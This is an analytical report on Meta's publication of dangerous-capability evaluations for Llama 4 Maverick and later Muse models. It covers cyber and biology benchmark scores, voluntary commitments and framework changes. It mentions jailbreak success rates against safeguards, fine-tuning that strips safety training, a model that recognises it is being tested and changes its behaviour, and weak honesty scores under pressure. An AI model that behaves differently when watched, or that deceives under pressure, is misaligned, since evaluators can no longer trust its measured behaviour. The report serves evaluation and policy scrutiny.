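A developer can make this argument openly. Kahn and Nolan reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month, it said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". They pointed out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that OpenAI had tested and judged safe to release, and might have crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not. The same objection applies to Maverick and Llama 3 405B.

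## What later tests of Llama 4 Maverick measured

The Llama 4 card doesn't include dangerous-capability scores, but Meta later published some for Llama 4 Maverick in its report on Code World Model (CWM), the coding model that it rated "moderate". Before releasing CWM's weights, Meta ran cyber, chemical and biological tests on it and on three open-weight models that were already available: Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

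The figures below come from a copy of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* dated 11 May 2026, but the report is older. Meta's research site dates it to 24 September 2025, and Code World Model's technical paper, *CWM*, dated five days later, already refers to the assessment. Maverick's scores therefore seem to have become public between five and six months after its weights.

### How Meta ran the cyber tests

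Meta used a multiple-choice knowledge test and three sets of practical challenges. For the challenges, it gave every model the same simple agent program. The model writes Bash (system commands) or Python code, and the agent runs it in the challenge environment and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge, and Meta counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

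This method is much better than the one Google's researchers criticised in 2024, because the models could reason at length, run programs and learn from their mistakes. Meta mostly used the settings that each developer recommends, but it raised Maverick's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, so that the ten attempts would differ. Meta found that successful attempts usually finished well before the time limit, so a longer limit would probably have made little difference with this agent.

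### Maverick's cyber scores

| Test | What the model had to do | Maverick | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge | 70.5% | 61.4–69.0% |
| Cybench | Solve public hacking challenges from past professional-level competitions, without hints | 7 of 40 | 10 or 11 of 40 |
| Hack The Box, whole machines | Take over practice machines from a popular training site | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
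| Hack The Box, intermediate steps | Complete steps towards a takeover, with help after each failure | 54.2% on average | 41.0–53.7% |
| Native code exploitation | Attack flaws in compiled programs, usually in order to run code on a remote machine | 1 of 12 | 1 or 2 of 12 |

Maverick scored highest of the four models on the knowledge test and on intermediate steps, and lowest on Cybench. It seems to have had at least as much knowledge of hacking as the others but to have been no better at completing an attack.

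Maverick scored 54.2% with help from Meta, so the score doesn't mean that it got halfway into a typical machine by itself. Meta told the agent which kinds of flaw were present and which steps to complete. When the agent failed a step, Meta supplied the correct result and let it try the next one. For instance, if the agent couldn't find the vulnerable function in a web service, Meta gave it the function's name and it went on to write the attack. The score for each machine is also the best of ten attempts.

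A model can do well on this measure and still almost never complete an attack. Suppose a takeover has six steps and a model has a 54.2% chance of completing each one independently. Its chance of completing all six without help is 0.542⁶, or about 2.5%. (The number of steps is an assumption, and real steps are not independent.)

Scores for partial progress also vary with the challenges and the marking rules. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercially accessible models on ten challenges, each on a virtual machine, and the best model completed an average of only 35% of checkpoints. The two tests gave credit for different things, so this result doesn't show that Maverick is better than those models.

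### How precise the scores are

With only 40 challenges, chance can strongly affect the scores. Meta gives margins of error for the knowledge test but not for the practical ones. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 9% to 32% for 7 successes out of 40, and about 16% to 43% for gpt-oss-120b's 11 out of 40. These ranges overlap too much to show which model is better at such challenges.

Both models faced the same 40 challenges, which allows a sharper comparison. Meta's percentages for each difficulty level work out as follows:

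| Cybench difficulty | Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Medium | 0 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Hard | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

So gpt-oss-120b must have solved at least five challenges that Maverick failed, and Maverick must have solved at least one that gpt-oss-120b failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either model's favour, would happen about 22% of the time. This assumes the overlap most favourable to gpt-oss-120b, and the evidence for a difference would be even weaker if the models disagreed on more challenges.

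Oddly, Maverick solved a hard challenge but no medium ones. Meta points out that the difficulty labels reflect how quickly people solved each challenge in competition, which may not match what is difficult for a model. A published solution in Maverick's training data could also explain the result.

The two smaller sets of challenges give even less precise estimates. A model that could take over a quarter of such machines would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 35%. These results make it very unlikely that Maverick could reliably break into such targets with this agent, but they don't show that its success rate is zero.

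### An independent cyber test

Researchers led from New York University also tested Maverick, and it did worse. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges that were neither trivial nor prohibitively hard, judging difficulty by how many of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved each one. Their system divides the work among several specialised agents, and each model had one attempt per challenge.

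| Model | Challenges solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| Qwen3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 |

Maverick solved only very easy challenges and a few easy ones. It solved none in cryptography, forensics or binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs). DeepSeek V3 is the most useful comparison because the version that Shao and colleagues tested, from March 2025, already had public weights when Meta released Llama 4. An attacker who wanted an open model for this kind of work seems to have already had an option at least as good as Maverick, although the gap of seven challenges between the two models is too small to be certain.

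Maverick might have done better in a different set-up. Shao and colleagues used the agent system's default settings, including a limit of 4,096 tokens on a model's output, compared with 65,536 in Meta's tests. Their paper also shows how much an agent's results can depend on such settings. But Maverick was weak at hacking on its own in both their tests and Meta's, which used different agents and challenges.

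The researchers also had another model compare each attempt with an expert's solution. Across all the models, failed attempts were about as good as successful ones at gathering information and understanding the flaw, but much worse at carrying out the attack and adapting when something went wrong. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found a similar pattern in Maverick outside security. The model often began file and database tasks with sound reasoning and the right tools, then went wrong partway through, sometimes by inventing column names.

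### What the cyber scores mean for the April 2025 finding

In the Llama 4 card, Meta concluded that the models don't plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The later scores support this for attacks a model carries out by itself. Maverick couldn't take over a single practice machine even with hints, let alone the well-protected company network of Cyber 1. It completed one of 12 purpose-built tasks on the exploitation skills needed for Cyber 2, and that task was easy.

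Meta designed the practical tests around Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, so they provide almost no information about Cyber 3, which covers long-running scams. Meta acknowledges that its challenges leave out cloud systems, long attacks with many stages, and realistic company networks with defenders who respond. A real network would usually be harder to attack than a practice machine, so the results may overstate what the model could do against one. Meta also warns that testing an agent with only basic tools may underestimate what a model could do with better ones.

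The scores are also less reassuring about people who use Maverick as an assistant. Someone with some hacking skill could do the steps the model fails and leave the rest to it. The Hack The Box procedure resembles this, because Meta supplied the missing result after each failure, and Maverick could then complete about half the steps. That doesn't establish uplift, because these tests had no human participants and so no control group.

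The later report gives a reason to think that the finding was probably right about full automation. But none of this shows how good Meta's evidence was in April 2025, because Meta may have used different challenges then, and a poor test can still lead to a correct conclusion.

### The chemical and biological scores

The card reports no findings on chemical and biological weapons, so the later scores are the first evidence Meta has published about Maverick's capabilities in this area. Meta chose the tests to cover CB 1 and CB 2, which concern the spread of known kinds of weapon, and concentrated on biology. The only dedicated chemistry test is a multiple-choice quiz. In the table, the figure after each Maverick score is the 95% margin of error, which accounts for both the limited number of questions and the variation between runs.

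| Test | What it covers | Maverick (%) | Human experts (%) | Best of the other three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge of biology with possible harmful uses | 86.4 ± 1.8 | Not given | 86.3 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge of chemistry with possible harmful uses | 76.5 ± 4.2 | Not given | 73.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Practical troubleshooting in molecular biology | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 33.0 | 47.4 |
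| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 31.0 | 48.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 22.0 | 40.7 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | Hands-on knowledge, tested on safer stand-ins for dangerous agents | 71.8 ± 6.0 | Not given | 76.5 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | Same subject, harder format | 40.7 ± 8.8 | Not given | 42.2 |
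| BioLP-Bench | Finding the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol | 15.9 ± 2.6 | Not given | 25.0 |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Predicting, correcting and completing the steps of a protocol | 46.0 ± 4.8 | Not given | 51.0 |

Meta also ran three tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests, and reported the results only in a chart. All four models did worse than human experts, except when the models could use a search tool to find the relevant scientific paper.

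Maverick scored higher than the human experts on all three tests with a human score in the table. Only the molecular biology result is clearly higher, because Maverick's margins of error on the other two include the experts' scores. The experts' molecular biology score is the median among biologists who each answered a subset of questions in their own field, whereas the models answered every question. Meta gives the human scores a margin of zero, which can't be right for a small group of people answering different questions.

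The experts' low scores reflect the format as well as the difficulty. Each question on the virology test has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct answer exactly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's use of the test. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. A score of 27.3% is well above guessing. On WMDP-Bio, where each question has four options, guessing would earn 25%.

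These results make it harder to argue that Maverick lacked the relevant knowledge. If a model does about as well as specialists on troubleshooting questions, its assessment probably should not stop at the framework's absence test. If Meta had seen similar results in April 2025, an uplift study would have been the natural next step. Meta may not have had such results, since the paper introducing the virology test came out the same month as Llama 4.

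High scores on such tests don't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge related to biological risk, and real help might also depend on interpreting images or using tools. *BioTIER* (2026) describes an important gap between benchmark knowledge and capability in a real laboratory, but allows that AI could provide some uplift. Maverick's results are also uneven. It found the error in fewer than one in six protocols on BioLP-Bench, which required it to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

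The tests may also have missed some of Maverick's abilities, because Meta designed them for CWM. Meta left out tasks involving images, which Maverick accepts and CWM doesn't. In the full virology test, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. Meta also tried six system prompts on CWM, and the best raised its molecular biology score from 28.9% to 32.3%. Meta reports no similar search for Maverick, which ran without a system prompt, though the effect would probably have been small.

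Independent measurements of Maverick's chemical and biological abilities are hard to find. Concordia AI, which monitors risks from 15 developers' models, covers both areas, but its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gives mostly top scores and none for Llama 4. According to the summary, four models had outperformed human experts on BioLP-Bench by the third quarter of 2025. Maverick's score of 15.9% on that test suggests it was far behind the leaders.

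Meta's report also scores Maverick on honesty, which the 2025 framework does not cover. The MASK benchmark puts a model under pressure to contradict what it appears to know. In cases where testers could establish what the model knew, Maverick stayed honest or avoided the question 49.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

### Testing without retraining

Meta did not retrain the models before testing them, which is the most disputed choice in the report. It says it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it left out "malicious fine-tuning", in which an attacker trains a model to stop refusing or to become better at something harmful. Meta calls testing for this a valuable direction and says it intends to explore it in future evaluations.

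Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' evaluation reports, objected that this assumption makes no sense for open weights. Only one person needs the expertise to remove the refusals or add dangerous skills, because everyone else can download the modified weights once that person publishes them. Meta's own references further weaken its case, since they include a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov whose title describes removing safety fine-tuning from Llama 3 "in minutes".

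The Center for AI Policy had made the same complaint about an earlier model, writing in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta seemed to have run its catastrophic-risk tests only on the safest version of that model.

The effect of retraining on Maverick's scores would have depended on what it was retrained to do. Removing refusals would not have changed its scores on the multiple-choice and protocol questions, because Maverick refused none of them. Many of those questions are deliberately harmless stand-ins, so a model is unlikely to refuse them.

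Refusals could matter more in the practical cyber tests. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, and thought safety training might be the cause. Its report singles out gpt-oss-120b for these "soft refusals" on Cybench. Some of Maverick's failures may also have been soft refusals, but the report gives no rate for Maverick, so readers can't tell how many.

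The larger unknown is how much Maverick would improve at harmful tasks if someone trained it for them, for example on thousands of solved hacking challenges or on specialist biology. The published scores don't indicate this. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much such training matters for CWM's release, since an attacker could do the same to the open models that already existed. That reasoning works for a model released after many similar ones, but only if one of the earlier models would respond to the training about as well, which Meta didn't test.

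### The baseline argument

Meta rated CWM "moderate" by comparing it with other models. The argument goes like this:

1. CWM scored at or below the level of comparable open models.
2. Anyone can already download those models.
3. Releasing CWM therefore adds little to what an attacker can do.
4. CWM is within the moderate threshold.

The model's own card, Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, also describes the risk in relative terms, stating that CWM does not significantly increase it "compared to existing open source models". This claim is about added danger, so it would be true even if all four models were dangerous.

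The framework allows this reasoning because its baseline includes existing AI models, and Maverick was one of them. But Meta had released Maverick without publishing a risk level or any scores, and then used it as part of the standard for judging the next release. If Maverick had been a high-risk model that Meta released by mistake, CWM would have looked no worse than Maverick and would have received the same rating.

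For CWM, this circularity does little harm. On every capability test for which Meta gives exact scores, either Qwen3-Coder or gpt-oss-120b did at least as well as CWM, so Meta could have dropped Maverick and reached the same conclusion. It could almost have relied on gpt-oss-120b alone, which CWM beat only on WMDP-cyber, by 63.6% to 61.4%, a difference within the margins of error. OpenAI had published a model card for gpt-oss-120b, and Meta cites that card as an example of work on malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison would have used a better-documented model.

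Using the CWM report to settle Maverick's risk level would be circular. Meta tested the two models together, but the moderate rating applies to CWM and depends on Maverick already being available. Similar results therefore don't show that Maverick is also moderate risk, and a model that scores higher than a moderate-risk model could be at any risk level. Meta also couldn't have made the same comparison when it released Maverick in April 2025, because neither Qwen3-Coder nor gpt-oss-120b was out yet.

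Meta may have made a similar argument about Llama 4, comparing it with other models. Its reasoning about CWM makes it a little more likely that "introduce", in the Llama 4 card's cyber finding, meant only that Llama 4 added no risk beyond what its unnamed peers already posed. But the Llama 4 card covers a different model from CWM, and a different team may have written it.

Meta compared Maverick only with other open models, which is sensible when the question is what a release would add to the supply of open models. But those comparisons can't support Meta's broader conclusion that "current frontier LLMs" struggle with this kind of hacking. In the New York University study, Claude 4 Sonnet solved more than nine times as many challenges as Maverick. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models began completing expert-level cyber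 tasks in 2025.

### Later scores on the same tests

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives results for a newer Meta model on several of the tests used on Maverick. Comparisons between the two models are approximate because Meta may have changed the agent, the prompts or the selection of questions.

| Test | Maverick (%) | Muse Spark (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
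| WMDP-Bio | 86.4 | 88.4 | 2.0 |
| WMDP-Chem | 76.5 | 85.6 | 9.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.8 | 54.4 | 12.6 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 39.4 | 55.7 | 16.3 |
| WMDP-cyber | 70.5 | 89.8 | 19.3 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.3 | 49.7 | 22.4 |
| Cybench | 17.5, with ten attempts | 65.4, with one attempt | At least 47.9 |

Maverick solved seven of the 40 Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts, so its average success rate on a single attempt was between 1.75% and 17.5%. Muse Spark's single-attempt rate was 65.4%, so the change is larger than it looks from the two scores. Meta also quotes a higher figure from Anthropic, 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, on 37 of the 40 challenges.

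Maverick and Muse Spark scored only two points apart on WMDP-Bio, even though Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological threats. The test is therefore of little use for distinguishing moderate from high risk. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks in this field are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

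The troubleshooting tests separate the two models much better, and Maverick scores well below Muse Spark on them. This is modest evidence that Maverick was below the level at which Meta became concerned about Muse Spark. The evidence isn't stronger because Meta based that judgement on a wider set of tests, including some it never reported for Maverick, and because it doesn't give the score at which a model would move from moderate to high.

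## What Meta had promised to publish, and what it promises now

Meta did not publish dangerous-capability scores for Maverick until months after releasing it, in a report on a different model. Whether Meta had committed to publishing more at the release in April 2025 depends on three voluntary commitments. One is the transparency clause in its own framework. The others are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta signed at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the commitments that Meta and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023.

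| Commitment | Does it cover Llama 4? | What Meta had to publish | Did the card comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Yes | "Relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models | Yes, read literally |
| Seoul, 2024 | Arguable for Maverick, probably not for Scout | How it puts its risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards into practice | Arguable |
| White House, 2023 | Depends on the meaning of "current" | A report on each significant release, including safety evaluations and adversarial test results | Only in part, if Llama 4 is covered |

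### The framework's transparency clause

In section 2.2 of the 2025 framework, Meta says it plans to continue sharing "relevant information about how we develop and evaluate our models responsibly". Its examples are model cards, research papers, and guidance for companies that build on its models. The clause refers to "our models", not just the most advanced ones, so it covers Scout and Maverick even if the rest of the framework doesn't.

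Meta met the literal wording of this promise by publishing a card and a developer guide and describing its tests in general terms. The clause only states a plan, lets Meta decide what is "relevant", and covers how Meta evaluates its models, not what it finds. Meta also counts releasing the weights as a form of transparency, because outsiders can then assess the models themselves.

The case against Meta rests mainly on the word "continue". When Meta wrote the clause, the fullest example of its past practice was the Llama 3 paper, which described two uplift studies and gave conclusions on cyber risk and on chemical and biological risk. Meta also refers readers of the framework to its "Llama research papers" for details of the safeguards in earlier releases. Readers could reasonably have expected a similar paper for Llama 4, but the clause is so loose that Meta probably didn't break it.

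### The Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess severe risks from their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the summit. The companies also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, except for risky or commercially sensitive information.

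The commitments cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta used the same test in the introduction to its framework, so the doubts about whether the framework covers Maverick and Scout also apply to the commitments.

The Seoul text doesn't require a separate report on each model. Meta could say in its defence that the framework explains how the company manages risk, and that the model card confirms the company ran the kind of tests the framework describes.

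A framework is a plan, and readers need some evidence that the company followed it. The Llama 4 model card doesn't name the framework or give a risk level, so it doesn't show that Meta applied the framework's thresholds to the model. The exception for sensitive information could justify withholding test questions and perhaps scores, but it hardly explains the missing conclusion on chemical and biological weapons.

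If Maverick was in scope, Meta probably fell short of the purpose of this commitment, though the wording leaves room for disagreement. The card doesn't mention Meta giving governments the more detailed information, but Meta could have done so privately.

### The White House commitments

The 2023 commitments are the most specific about what reports should contain. Companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold information on dangerous capabilities if publishing it would be irresponsible.

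However, the commitments on particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the date of each new release.

If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, Maverick almost certainly qualifies, since Meta presented it as a competitor to GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. If the frontier moves, neither Scout nor Maverick qualifies, because stronger models were already available in April 2025. Both readings have odd results. A fixed frontier would eventually bring ordinary models into scope. With a moving one, a company whose models were always slightly behind the best would never have to report on any of them. The named examples slightly favour the fixed reading, because they would soon be out of date if the frontier moved.

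If the commitment covered Llama 4, Meta met it only in part. Meta published a document with the release and listed the kinds of safety test it had run. But it described its red teaming without giving results, and the allowance for sensitive findings about dangerous capabilities doesn't obviously extend to ordinary adversarial tests. If the commitment didn't cover Llama 4, Meta owed no report under it.

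### Legal duties

No reporting duty in EU or California law seems to have applied to Llama 4 when Meta released it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 45 times the estimate for Maverick.

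### What version 2 requires

In April 2026 Meta replaced the 2025 framework with version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta now promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". A report is due when Meta releases a frontier model trained from scratch, or after an update that uses much more computing power, crosses a risk threshold or materially increases dangerous capabilities, for example by giving the model new tools. Meta must update the report promptly if circumstances change enough to alter the risk assessment. Its examples include a move from closed deployment to open release.

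Meta also changed the thresholds. A model is now high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The 2025 test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, applies only to the critical level. A model also reaches that level if developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario. Staff assign the level before accounting for safeguards and then assess the remaining risk separately, so readers can learn about both the model and its protections.

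The change in baseline may matter more than the change in verb. In the cyber scenarios, Meta now compares the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". It also counts an outcome as net new if nobody can achieve it without general-purpose AI. These changes largely close the loophole that the 2025 rules left for a model no more dangerous than a rival's, although Meta will still publish scores for comparable models as context.

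Some labels are softer. "Stop development" is now "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" is now "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the change in wording, because the 2025 framework also allowed Meta to proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

Loss of control is a new risk area. Meta focuses on two ways it could begin. Developers might lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor what it does in operation.

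The most important addition for open weights is a promise that, if Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous domain and measure how capable it becomes. Meta also promises to consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. These promises address the main complaint about the Code World Model tests, which was that Meta left out malicious fine-tuning.

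### The Llama 4 card measured against the 2026 rules

Version 2 came a year after Llama 4, so Meta can't have breached it in April 2025. The comparison below shows how far the card was from what Meta now considers adequate.

| Content required by version 2 | What the Llama 4 card has | Would it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A report published in connection with the release | A card on release day | Yes on timing |
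| A risk level, with reasons | No level | No |
| Results for each risk domain | An overall cyber finding; no scores, and no chemical or biological finding | No |
| Elicitation methods, time and resources spent, and evaluators' access | No description | No |
| Results for comparable models | Unnamed "peer models" in the cyber tests, without scores | No |
| Human expert baselines, where available and relevant | None | No, if the tests had baselines |
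| Evidence that safeguards are adequate | Descriptions of safety training and filters, without results | No |
| Known problems with applying the tests to real risks | A general warning that testing can't cover every scenario | Barely |
| The reasoning and internal process behind the release | No description | No |
| Reasons for leaving information out | None | No |

Meta could have closed several of these gaps without running another test, for instance by naming the peer models or explaining why it withheld information.

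Under version 2, Meta will report "as much detail as possible" but may redact trade secrets, and it promises to explain redactions only as far as it can without creating undue risk. The statement of scope doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count as "Frontier AI", so Meta could still have argued that Scout and Maverick were too far behind the leading models to need a report.

For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, Version 2 gives the example of a model that scores below 75% on every category of simple hacking challenge, with ten attempts at each. Such a model is moderate risk or lower, and Meta doesn't need to run more realistic tests on it. Meta lists Cybench as a possible source of these challenges. Maverick later solved 17.5% of Cybench within ten attempts, so it would very probably have stayed below the threshold. The main reservation is that Meta didn't train Maverick for hacking before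 that test, although it now promises to do so for models it may release openly.

Under its chemical and biological rules, Meta says it will use performance thresholds where possible, such as the performance of domain experts. A model that reaches a threshold gets a deeper assessment. If the threshold were expert performance, Maverick's molecular biology score would have obliged Meta to investigate further before settling on a moderate rating.

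### The Muse Spark report

Meta announced its first report under the new rules on 8 April 2026, together with version 2. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) promises that the company will share what it found, how it tested its models and where its evaluations fell short. The available copy of the report is dated 28 April, so Meta either revised it or published it almost three weeks after the announcement.

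Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. Muse Spark is a closed model that powers Meta's assistant, and Meta rated it as follows:

| Risk area | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cyber | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

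Meta gave Muse Spark the high rating because the model performed well enough that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological threat scenario. Nothing in the Llama 4 card indicates how Meta dealt with such doubt in 2025.

The Muse Spark report includes most of the details missing from the Llama 4 card. Meta names GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main comparison models and describes the settings it used for them. It tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training, to estimate the upper limit of what the model could do. It names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the risk levels.

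Meta also reports unflattering results. Attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation got past Muse Spark's protections 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model it had observed. Meta then found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities.

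Meta gives refusal rates for its chemical and biological safeguards but withholds the full list of protections because publishing it would weaken them. The deployed system refused or answered safely in 98.0% of cases on BioTIER, a set of prompts about information that could support biological weapons development. In version 2, Meta gives illustrative minimums of 80% for that test and 40% when attackers use typical methods of getting around refusals. It is reasonable to rely on such figures for a closed service, but they are much less useful for a model with open weights.

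The report has gaps too. Meta compares Muse Spark with three open models, labeled only A, B and C, on its most sensitive tests, which cover practical obstacles to chemical and biological attacks. Meta openly states the other two gaps. It postponed a full assessment of CB 3, the development of novel biological weapons, until a future deployment required one, and it ran no malicious fine-tuning tests because users had no access to the weights.

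### Later Muse models and open weights

Meta has published further reports as the Muse family has grown. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a variant of the model and repeats only the tests most relevant to that variant's abilities and planned use. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, covers a release that outside developers could use through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model.

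Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 remained high risk for chemical and biological threats, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk for cyber threats. The model solved 92.9% of Cybench challenges on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. Meta judged that safeguards reduced both risks to moderate or lower. The safeguards include refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse, and analysis of users' activity over long periods. The last two work only while Meta runs the model and can see how people use it.

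Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. A copy of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, has a preparedness section on chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. The section rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, so Meta has now included a risk level in an open-weight model's card.

A much larger open release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Maverick. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta doesn't appear to have published a separate preparedness report at launch. One may follow, or the assessment may be in the model card, as it was for Glimmer.

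Meta had already assessed earlier versions of Muse Spark under the framework, though it might say that Muse Spark Open is no longer a frontier model. TechCentral.ie reported that Meta had recently launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced closed model, and that Alexandr Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Even so, Version 2 requires a prompt update when a change such as a move to open release materially alters the risk assessment, and the loss of Meta's monitoring seems to be a clear example of such a change.

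The report would need to explain how Meta reduced the risk without that monitoring. Under version 2, a model with minor modifications keeps the original's risk level and needs at least equivalent safeguards. If Muse Spark 1.2 is a more substantial update, Meta has to do a new assessment, and the model is unlikely to be much less capable in biology or hacking than Muse Spark 1.1.

The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails. That could stop casual misuse, but to justify a moderate rating under its own rules, Meta would also have to show that the protection survives further training by an attacker, or that the model can't substantially contribute to an attack even with that protection removed.
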